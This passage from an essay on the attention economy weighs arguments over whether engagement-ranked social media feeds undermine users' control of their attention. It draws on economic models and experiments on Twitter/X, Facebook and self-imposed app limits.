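Tran and Puri think the attention economy routinely violates these rights. Chomanski leaves the question open because it depends on how serious the distractions are and whether users have really agreed to them. Not every violation calls for a law. Students who loudly play a board game beside a roommate who is trying to study may violate her right to attention, but few people would want the police involved.

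Fortney thinks that all three writers have left out a right to strengthen one's capacity to control attention, which includes a claim to the support that this requires. Buddhist texts describe the ordinary mind as "trembling" and "fickle", with a weak control over attention that training can improve. The right to direct one's attention as one pleases is of little use to people whose attention drifts regardless of what they want. In a discussion of monasteries, the Buddhist scholar Buddhaghosa listed some of the conditions for such training, including adequate food and medicine, few chores, good friends and learned elders.

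An app that gradually weakened its users' concentration would violate Fortney's additional right even if each distraction was minor. Fortney explains why such an effect would be wrong but doesn't claim that any actual app has had it.

### The trouble with "hijacking"

People often say that feeds hijack attention. The word "hijack" suggests that there are two kinds of attention, one that people direct according to their goals and one that a flash or a noise captures, and that feeds work by triggering the second. Some philosophers of mind object that this division is too crude, because past experience also influences what people notice. Something that was rewarding before may stand out now even if it is irrelevant to a person's current goals.

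Habits are similarly hard to classify. Nina may now reach for her phone at dinner automatically, but she formed the habit over many evenings when she judged the phone worth a look, so neither "pure compulsion" nor "free choice" describes it well. The same problem affects accounts of addiction that treat compulsion and choice as the only two possibilities.

Critics of feeds sometimes also treat willpower as a supply that runs down with use, an idea known as ego depletion. Williams relies on it to explain the burden of self-regulation, but psychologists have since had great difficulty replicating the original findings. He could drop it without much loss, because his comparison with Tetris is about losing control, not running out of willpower.

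This objection doesn't excuse the platforms. If choice and compulsion are usually both present to some degree, a company can't defend itself by saying that users could always have stopped. The objection mainly weakens the more dramatic accounts of how feeds cause harm, but it does little to the claim that they make it harder to direct attention deliberately, because that claim doesn't depend on hijacking.

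### Sorting on the user's behalf

The case that recommenders extend users' control starts with the volume of posts. Suppose Nina follows 500 accounts that post three times a day on average. Reading all 1,500 posts at five seconds each would take her just over two hours. If she has ten minutes, a chronological feed shows her the latest 120 posts, whatever they are. An account that posts thirty times a day takes up ten times as much of the feed as a friend who posts three times. The feed also covers only accounts she already follows, which post a tiny part of what she might want to see.

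Nina could mute reposts or sort accounts into lists, but then she would have to do the sorting herself. Lazar and colleagues point out that strict time order also makes conversation across time zones harder, because the newest posts crowd out slightly older ones that matter more. If Sam moves abroad and posts while Nina is asleep, she may never see what he wrote.

A defender of feeds can conclude that delegating the sorting is a way of controlling one's attention. An executive who has an assistant sort her mail doesn't lose control of her correspondence, and she gains time for the letters that matter. The comparison works only if the assistant follows her priorities and she can correct mistakes. The executive would have reason to worry if the assistant also took payment from the senders.

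Many critics accept the case for delegation. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, grant that recommenders could in principle help people focus on what matters, though they think current designs tend to interfere with moral skill. So the need for sorting is a good argument against abolishing recommenders, but a much weaker argument for the current ones.

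### Choice, exit and paternalism

A second defence is that control never left the user. Nobody forces people to open YouTube or Spotify, and those who do presumably expect to gain more than the attention they give up. Billions of people keep coming back. Anyone who finds the advertisements too high a price can often pay for a version without them or install a blocker, which the reader of a printed newspaper cannot do. (A paid version may remove the advertisements and leave the recommender as it was, however.)

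Williams thinks that continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction. A free service benefits its users at once but takes their attention in small amounts over years, so they never reach a moment when the loss becomes intolerable. This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test by watching what people do. If leaving is evidence that feeds are harmful, and staying is evidence that the harm is gradual, no pattern of use could count against his view. Testing it would require other evidence, such as what people choose when someone offers them a different feed or a limit on their own use.

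Newman (2026) also questions the appeal to free choice, arguing in *Attention Capitalism* that the law has steered activity into attention markets. If so, the size of those markets partly reflects legal decisions and not only what consumers wanted.

Defenders of free choice usually rely on competition, since a platform that serves people badly should lose them to a better one. Williams believes that competition drives companies to exploit people's impulses. Both could be right about different kinds of competition. If users can judge what a service does for them over the long run, competition should improve it, but if they respond mainly to what attracts them in the moment, competition may make it worse. Mariani's *Regulating the Attention Economy* (2026) defends user autonomy as the standard for antitrust law and argues that more competition should not be the guiding aim in regulating attention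 markets.

Defenders also object that protecting people from their own choices is paternalist. A law that made every feed stop after twenty minutes would have helped Nina on the night she forgot Sam, but it would also interrupt a nurse who unwinds after a late shift with an hour of cookery videos and has never regretted it. Lawmakers would be overruling the nurse's judgement about her own evening to correct Nina's.

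This objection applies to some reforms more than others. Letting people set their own limits overrules nobody, and banning distractions that users never agreed to protects them from other people's decisions rather than their own. Williams would add that no design is neutral, so someone at the company has already decided how easy it is for the nurse to stop. A defender can answer that she can leave an app if she dislikes its design, but she can't opt out of a law.

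Campbell (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention*, accepts the charge and argues that "coercive paternalism" is the right response to a market that violates people's rights. Campbell considers it better than two gentler alternatives, nudging people towards better habits and relying on "social antibodies", the customs a society develops to protect itself from something harmful. Few defenders of the platforms will accept the premise about rights, and for anyone who rejects it, the argument doesn't answer the nurse's complaint.

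### What the market sells

Apart from what happens to a user's control, one can also ask whether companies ought to trade attention at all. *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (Castro and Pham, 2020) describes two kinds of transaction. In the first, users give a company their attention in return for a service. In the second, the company auctions that attention to advertisers. Nina takes part only in the first.

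The company can't hand over people's attention as a shop hands over a loaf of bread. According to Browne and Watzl (2026), in *The attention market—and what is wrong with it*, the market trades instead in an ability to influence that attention. They compare it, with some reservations, to the labour market. An employer who hires someone for the day acquires some say over what that person does, without owning them. Similarly, an advertiser who buys a place in Nina's feed acquires a chance to influence what she looks at.

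If the wrong lies in this trade, it may be present even on evenings that Nina enjoys and doesn't regret, so showing that most users are content would not be enough to answer the critic. The comparison with labour also suggests remedies other than abolition, since societies that allow employment still limit working hours and give workers a say over their conditions. But unlike workers, who bargain over a wage and know when the shift ends, most users of a feed have agreed to neither a price nor a stopping time.

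For Campbell, the wrong is that the market ignores the boundary between commercial and non-commercial parts of life. A message from Sam is part of a friendship, but Nina receives it through a product that makes money from her attention while she looks for it.

One objection to arguments of this kind is that newspapers and commercial television sold their audiences' attention long before recommenders existed. Either those businesses were wrong too, or the wrong depends on something newer, such as the amount of personal data or the hours involved. The argument may also miss some cases that trouble critics, because a company can compete for people's time without selling it to advertisers. Williams quotes Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix, as saying that the company competed with Snapchat, YouTube and sleep for its customers' time. Netflix relied on subscriptions at that point.

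### Where the two views disagree about the facts

Some of these disputes are about values. No experiment can show whether a majority may restrict the nurse's viewing for Nina's sake, or whether influence over attention should be for sale. *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (2025) rejects the assumption, shared by many on both sides, that attention is a tool for satisfying one's desires. But much of the disagreement is factual, and the answers need not all favour the same side.

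| Question | What critics expect | What defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| On reflection, do people want what engages them? | Many would choose a noticeably different feed | Most would choose something close to what they get |
| Do people use feeds more than they would choose to, and why? | The excess is large, and ranking causes much of it | The excess is small, or comes mainly from habit, friends and the interface |
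| Do feeds change what people want? | Long use shifts tastes towards whatever holds attention | Feeds mostly follow tastes that people already have |
| Why do few people use the controls that platforms offer? | The controls are hard to find or do little | Most people are content with the feed as it is |
| Can people who want to use feeds less manage it? | Their own limits often fail unless the design or the law changes | Simple limits are enough for those who want them |
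| Do people leave platforms that serve them badly? | Their friends and the platform's hold on data keep them there | They switch when something better appears |

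## Do people want, on reflection, what engages them?

Even a platform whose owners cared only about users' happiness could make those users worse off, because it records what people do, not what they gain from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping somebody will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without much worry.

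### Two selves and one feed

One model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account how the impulsive self tends to behave.

Four numbers describe a visit. While the reflective self is still interested, an item is worth $v$ to it on average, and the time spent on the item would otherwise have been worth $W$. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. An item makes the impulsive self carry on with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

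The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. After that it has had enough, but the user keeps going for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These extra items are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost $W$ each. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net gain $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

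If $S$ would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that for Nina $W$ is 1, $v$ is 2 and $q$ is 0.8, so she wants five videos and gains 1 from each. If $p$ is 0, she watches five and gains 5 in total. If the platform switches to videos with a $p$ of 0.75, she watches three more than she wanted, which makes her visit 60% longer but cuts her gain to 5 − 3 = 2.

Now suppose the platform instead finds videos that hold her real interest for longer, so $q$ rises to 0.875 while $p$ stays at 0. She again watches eight videos, but this time her gain is 8. Her visit is equally long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from its length whether the change helped her.

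Videos that are hard to put down are often also more fun, so a change in $p$ may also change $v$. The last column of the table covers the case where each video is worth $2+p$.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Videos per visit | Nina's gain if each video is worth 2 | Nina's gain if each is worth $2+p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | Negative, so she stays away | 0.5 |

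If the value of the videos is fixed, every increase in $p$ hurts her. At a $p$ of about 0.83 she watches ten videos and gains nothing, and beyond that she stops opening the app. The platform would see her visits grow steadily longer and then stop abruptly, much like a heavy user who suddenly deletes an account. If the videos also become more valuable as $p$ rises, engagement and welfare both increase until $p$ is about 0.55, after which engagement keeps rising but welfare falls. At 0.8 she watches four videos she didn't want, yet she is as well off as when she watched no unwanted videos. So a platform that tried only to minimise regretted viewing could also serve her badly.

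Engagement can be a poor measure of welfare even for a user with no impulsive self. If the platform pads out its instructional videos so that each is worth only 1.4 and Nina needs ten of them, her engagement doubles while her gain falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising welfare.

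The model counts Nina's unwanted fifty minutes as a loss, which the pull measure could not do. But it assumes that her reflective self is right about what is good for her, and someone who thinks her planning self undervalues silliness would read the table differently. It also assumes that she can predict her gain accurately on average. If she underestimated $p$, she might keep opening an app that left her worse off, and the platform would miss the warning that her leaving would have given.

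The model shows what can happen, but a platform would need other data to know which case applies to it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. A platform could also count visitors, since longer visits from fewer people are a bad sign.

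### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' own judgements. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order, so they didn't know which tweets the ranking had chosen. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

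Overall, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, and the ranked political tweets were also much angrier. People's behaviour favours the ranking more clearly. In Twitter's internal tests, it increased the time people spent on the platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement.

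Overall, the engagement-based ranking satisfied users slightly more than the chronological feed did. This gives some support to defenders of feeds, who expect most people to choose something close to what they get. However, a chronological feed is a low standard because its tweets aren't selected for quality, so beating it by a small margin doesn't show that the ranking comes close to what people would choose for themselves. The results for political tweets favor the critics, though the difference of 0.18 standard deviations is modest.

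Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten or so tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated highest. These feeds had less anger and less hostility between political camps than the engagement feed. But almost all the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostile content fell considerably without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

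The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study recorded their feeds at only one point in time. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them. Participants gave quick answers about each of twenty tweets, which measure their stated preferences rather than their reflective ones.

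Satisfaction and engagement may agree better over longer periods. Milli and colleagues cite the workshop where staff from seven platforms agreed that using survey responses about individual items to rank content can improve retention. In the model, retention depends on the reflective self's decision to open the app, so it should be a better indicator of welfare than visit length.

People can also be satisfied with a feed that serves them poorly in other ways. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a University of Copenhagen account of a study led by the psychologist Jason Burton, reports that engagement ranking "feels good but may mislead". Someone who uses a feed to learn about the world might enjoy it without becoming better informed.

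### The posts people reply to

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with people's basic values rather than their ratings of single posts. The researchers, at MIT, Stanford and other universities, recruited 715 American users, chosen to match the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. They asked each person which of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, mattered to them. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

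They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). People's own values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so they had broadly chosen accounts that suited them. But their values correlated at −0.150 with the values the ranking amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

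Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, at 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes, so a Democrat who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes may be shown more such posts.

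Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on behaviour are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Stanford University (2026) goes beyond the results in its summary of the study. It says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in the study likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted users' values. It also says a feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study didn't compare better and worse algorithms. If the explanation is right, much of the problem comes from the weight given to replies, which the company could reduce while still ranking by engagement.

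It is also unclear how much a mismatch of values matters to a reader. Someone who cares about nature may want to read a post in favour of a new pipeline, if only to know what the other side is planning. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) measures people's wishes about the feed more directly, because participants chose which values should rank higher. The order they produced was uncorrelated with the engagement feed's, which is a weaker result than a negative correlation. It means only that the engagement order could not be used to predict the order people had asked for.

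### Young adults choose the news

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar ones in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but didn't engage with such posts any more than with the rest.

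Kim and colleagues interviewed participants and had each one pick one of three invented users, such as a 21-year-old conservative, and build a news feed for that person from 15 posts. They compared these feeds with one that ordered the same posts by how much engagement the posts had originally drawn on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants ranked reliable sources higher and still included views from both political sides. Most also said they preferred their own feed to the engagement-ranked one.

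These results can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four people who had no gap between their coins and their behaviour. The engagement feed was also simplified, since it wasn't personalised to anybody. A larger problem is that participants were choosing for invented people, not for themselves. The researchers did this to make participants less anxious about how their own tastes would look, but many people would recommend a documentary to a younger cousin and never watch it themselves.

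Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake. People can therefore know what they want and still fail to recognise it. A feed that closely followed these two participants' choices, impulsive or careful, would have repeated the mistake.

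### Whether people's answers are any better

What people say they like may differ from what they choose because they claim nobler tastes than they have. Netflix had this problem with its star ratings. Viewers rated "guilty pleasures" and "great films" differently for reasons that didn't match what they went on to watch. Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down in 2017. According to *Simple Surveys* (2019), company spokespeople said the change was partly meant to flatten such distinctions, so that ratings would agree better with viewing.

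Netflix's star ratings may not have been wrong. A viewer can think a war film is better than a baking contest and still prefer to watch the contest on a Tuesday night. The stars may have recorded an honest opinion of the film, which is different from a wish to see more like it. Netflix chose to rely on what people watched over how they rated it, which was useful for predicting viewing but didn't show what people wanted on reflection.

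Answers also depend on when and how somebody asks. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains that a rating can change with the wording of the question, the person's mood, the examples they have in mind and the time since they watched or read the item. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), information about who else liked an item affected how interested people said they were in trying it, but the effect didn't carry over to their ratings after they had tried it. A survey taken before people try an item may therefore measure something different from one taken afterwards.

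People's stated interests partly predict what they read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had listed in their profiles with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the topic they read most was on their list, against about 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists among users. But on average, only 23% of the topics that were either on a person's list or among their most-read topics were in both. Some of the difference may come from vanity, but much of it could equally come from circumstance, since few people would list "floods" as an interest before their town had one.

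In the Twitter study, participants asked for fewer attacks on their own side but about the same number on their opponents as before. This counts against the idea that people mainly give answers that make them look good, because participants who wanted to look fair-minded should have asked for fewer attacks on their opponents.

People's engagement can misrepresent what they want for reasons that have little to do with weak willpower. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people saw versions of a popular Reddit feed in which the same post appeared at different heights. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would engage with it by about 40%. Their opinion of its quality, relevance and trustworthiness didn't change, and they rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choice. A system that treated those clicks as preferences would rate the top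 post as better liked, when people had mostly just seen it first. Lazar and colleagues add that people who dislike angry posts may still engage with them because they underestimate the cumulative harm, or because the feed offers nothing better.

### Separating the two errors

When people say they want one thing but do another, they may be acting on impulse, or they may be giving answers that make them look good. To tell which, researchers need situations in which the two explanations predict different results.

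| What researchers could do | Expected result if behaviour misleads | Expected result if answers mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the feed they asked for, without telling them which feed they have, and ask each day how they liked it | They like it better than the old feed | They find it dull |
| Let people pay a little today to decide which feed they will get next week | They pay for the feed they asked for | They pay to keep the old one |
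| Pause the feed at random moments | Many leave once they have a moment to think | Most carry on |
| Vary how private people believe their answers to be | Their answers stay the same | They admit to more guilty pleasures in private |

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed the random pause, reasoning that it gives the reflective self a chance to take over. It is the only test in the table that requires no questions, so flattering answers can't affect it. The payment test has a different advantage, which is that people pay for their choice while the tempting video is still a week away. Someone who pays for more history videos is probably not just trying to impress a researcher. Both errors could occur in the same person, who might leave at every pause and also exaggerate a love of history.

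Some recent experiments come close to the first test. They changed people's feeds and asked about the experience, but none gave people the feed they had asked for. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. People had a positive experience with a chronological feed and with one designed to tone down extreme posts, and both showed them less contentious content than an engagement-ranked feed did. So the feeds could leave out at least some of what the engagement ranking promoted without spoiling people's enjoyment.

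A larger experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, added reliable news or showed posts likely to appeal to both parties. Participants didn't know whether they had one of these or the platform's usual ranking. Across the five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Reports of positive experiences fell slightly overall.

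On X, people spent a little more time with feeds that researchers designed to be better for them, but the pooled results showed no sign that they enjoyed the experience more. The researchers chose the goals, such as reducing hostility between parties, and the alternative feeds did reduce it slightly. A feed can be better for public debate and still be a little less pleasant to read, so the result is better evidence about the effects of replacing one designer's aims with another's than about what users would choose on reflection.

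## How much use exceeds what people would choose, and how much of it ranking causes

One way to measure unwanted use is to let people limit their use in advance and see how far it falls. Economists say people have a self-control problem when they plan one thing and then do another. People who know they have this problem may want a commitment device, which is a limit they set on their own later choices, such as a daily cap on an app.

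Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, *Digital Addiction*) offered such a device to American adults in a field experiment in spring and summer 2020. They recruited about 2,000 people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the tracked apps before the experiment began.

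### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, since using the apps less for a while made people want them less afterwards.

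Participants expected this, predicting on average that the payment would cut their use by 52 minutes and that some of the cut would last. They knew about the payment three weeks before it began, so anyone who took the habit fully into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Before the payment began, participants cut down by only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such people. They seem to have understood that the apps were habit-forming but paid little attention to this when deciding how much to use them.

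For the second treatment, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit in a moment of temptation. When the time ran out, the tool closed the app. Depending on the version, users could then get more time immediately, after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all.

Limits were optional, but 89% of participants set at least one low enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Slightly more than half of that time went to other apps on the phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. When offered money to give up the tool for three weeks, the average participant was willing to forgo $4.20 to keep it. This is hard to explain unless people expected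 to use the apps more than they wanted to.

The control group, however, repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded people of their recent use. Many participants who set limits extended their time when they reached one. Participants' limits across all their apps would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, far more than the actual reduction.

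*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the experiment, explains why good commitment devices are hard to design. If people cannot lift a limit, it may lock them out when they have a good reason to continue, and they may then abandon the tool, but a limit they can lift immediately does little. A short delay could be a compromise if temptation fades quickly, because a person deciding whether to use Instagram in five minutes may judge more calmly than one deciding whether to use it now.

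### How 24 minutes becomes 48

The figure that people usually quote from this work is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, and the difference comes from a model of habit. In its simpler version, use depends on past use and on temptation:

$$x_t = a + \lambda s_t + \frac{\gamma}{k}, \qquad s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

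Here $x_t$ is daily use in a three-week period, $s_t$ is the stock of habit left by earlier use, and $a$ is everything else that makes the apps worth using. Temptation, $\gamma$, is the extra value per hour that people act on in the moment but would not have counted in advance. The number $k$ measures how quickly the value of another hour falls as use rises.

In the experiment, a payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so $k$ is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68. The limits cut use by 24 minutes in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, $\gamma$ is 2.68 × 24/60, or roughly $1.09 an hour with unrounded figures. Allcott and colleagues estimate from how the payment's effect faded that $\lambda$ is 1.15 and $\rho$ is 0.30.

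If use stays constant for long enough, the stock of habit settles at $\rho/(1-\rho)$, or about 0.43, times daily use. Multiplying this by $\lambda$ gives 0.49, so nearly half of any lasting cut comes from weaker habit. If the total cut is $D$, then

$$D = 24 + 0.49\,D$$

which gives a $D$ of about 48 minutes. Without temptation, people would use the apps 24 minutes less at first, and the weaker habit would eventually remove another 24.

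The experiment observed only the first half of this. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% reduction is therefore better supported than the 31% figure, which depends on assumptions about what would happen later. Those assumptions don't obviously exaggerate the problem, since most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger figures, as did weighting the participants to resemble American adults.

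Individuals also vary widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the first survey, about 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Both treatments improved answers about phone use and well-being two to three times as much among participants who had shown more interest in cutting down. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would restrict many people who have little to gain from it.

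Allcott and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when screen time was unusually high, although people's feelings about their phone use had not changed much since 2019. Short-video feeds have spread widely since then. Participants were volunteers, averaged 34 years old and were all at least 18. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and a tool that was only available in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. The model also leaves out how one person's use draws in others.

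### What the extra time costs

In the earlier model, the moreish videos were worth nothing to Nina's reflective self once she had seen enough. In this model, unwanted minutes still have some value to the user, but less than whatever she would otherwise have done. The first unwanted minute is worth almost as much as the alternative, and the last is worth $1.09 an hour less, so the average loss is half that, or about 55 cents an hour. For 24 unwanted minutes a day, the loss is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants gave up to keep their limits.

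For 254 million American users, the loss totals about $20.3 billion a year, or $80 each. The brief compares this total with estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. These estimates range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in the United States for individual platforms. If both sets of figures are roughly right, people can use social media considerably more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it.

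However, the cost estimate covers only the first 24 of the 48 minutes and leaves out anything that changes after months of lower use. Allcott and colleagues say that people might find more peace of mind, or might come to regret losing touch with friends online.

Self-reported well-being changed only modestly. The payment raised a general index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people said they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression within a few weeks. The clearest benefit was to people's control of their attention, as critics such as Williams would expect.

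### Staying because others stay

The estimates of consumer surplus may also be too generous because they leave out harm to people who don't use the platform. A 2025 study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and others found that social media appears to benefit users when researchers consider each user alone, but that the total effect is negative once they include this harm. This is a collective trap, in which people stay on a platform because others do, though many would prefer that it didn't exist.

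Suppose that Nina and her friends make all their plans on one app. Suppose also that, compared with a month in which nobody uses the app, a month in which they all use it is worth $5 less to each of them, and a month in which only Nina is off it is worth $20 less to her, because she doesn't hear about parties until the day after. If a researcher asks how much money she would need to quit on her own, she will say $15, and the researcher may record this as the benefit she gets from the app. Yet she and each of her friends would be $5 better off if they all quit together.

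Nina would decide in advance to keep using the app, so she doesn't have a self-control problem. She wouldn't set a limit, and her use wouldn't count towards the 31%. A different ranking wouldn't free her to leave, because her friends would still be on the app. It would help if people could leave together. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed.

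The two problems can also reinforce each other. If Sam stays online longer than he means to, the app becomes livelier and harder for Nina to ignore, and her longer visits then have the same effect on him. This effect is probably strongest on platforms where people mainly follow friends. On newer platforms, where strangers make most of the videos, friends' presence matters less, although users still need enough people to make videos.

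### Whether overuse is addiction

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, a common definition in economics that lets them measure the degree of each. The definition sets no minimum, so someone who scrolls for ten minutes longer than planned, and whose habit grows a little as a result, has a mild addiction in this sense even if it does no serious harm.

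Psychiatrists use "addiction" for something more severe. The main American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people struggle to control a behaviour and persist with it despite harm. It does not recognise social media addiction as a disorder. The definition also matters outside research, because thousands of American lawsuits now allege that platforms are addictive by design.

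Estimates of how many people are addicted vary widely with the definition. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of a more severe kind. The moderate signs included checking one's phone immediately on waking. More than 70% of participants did this, but it may mean little more than turning off an alarm and reading the messages on the screen. On average, only 11% of participants reported each severe sign, such as losing sleep. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that about one in four people worldwide show signs of problematic or addictive use.

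The experiment gives some support to each side of this dispute. Most people who received a simple tool used it and cut down, so they were hardly helpless. But they needed software to close the app for them, and they gave up money to keep it. "Overuse" describes most of these people better than "addiction" because it doesn't imply illness, but it would understate the problem of someone who repeatedly loses sleep or work to an app and can't stop.

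### Taking away the ranking

The 31% measures overuse of whole apps, including their notifications, autoplay and messages as well as their ranking. Games and messaging were among the nine kinds of app that participants most wanted to use less. Messaging apps usually just show the latest messages, so people can overuse apps that recommend very little.

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking, because the rest of the app stays the same. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this for consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent substantially less time on both platforms. El Malki and colleagues put the drop in time spent in Meta's 2020 experiments at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

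Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years to compare them with everyone else. By November 2021, this group was getting about 38% fewer impressions a day. An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen, so the difference may reflect slower scrolling as well as less time on Twitter.

Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment on X found smaller effects, which depended on the direction of the switch. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. For instance, 82% of people who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the other way lowered the index by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

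Turning the algorithm off may not fully undo its effects, because people may still follow accounts it showed them. If so, experiments that remove ranking from long-time users underestimate how much it affects use. But the two estimates from X are too imprecise to rule out that turning the algorithm on and turning it off have equally large effects.

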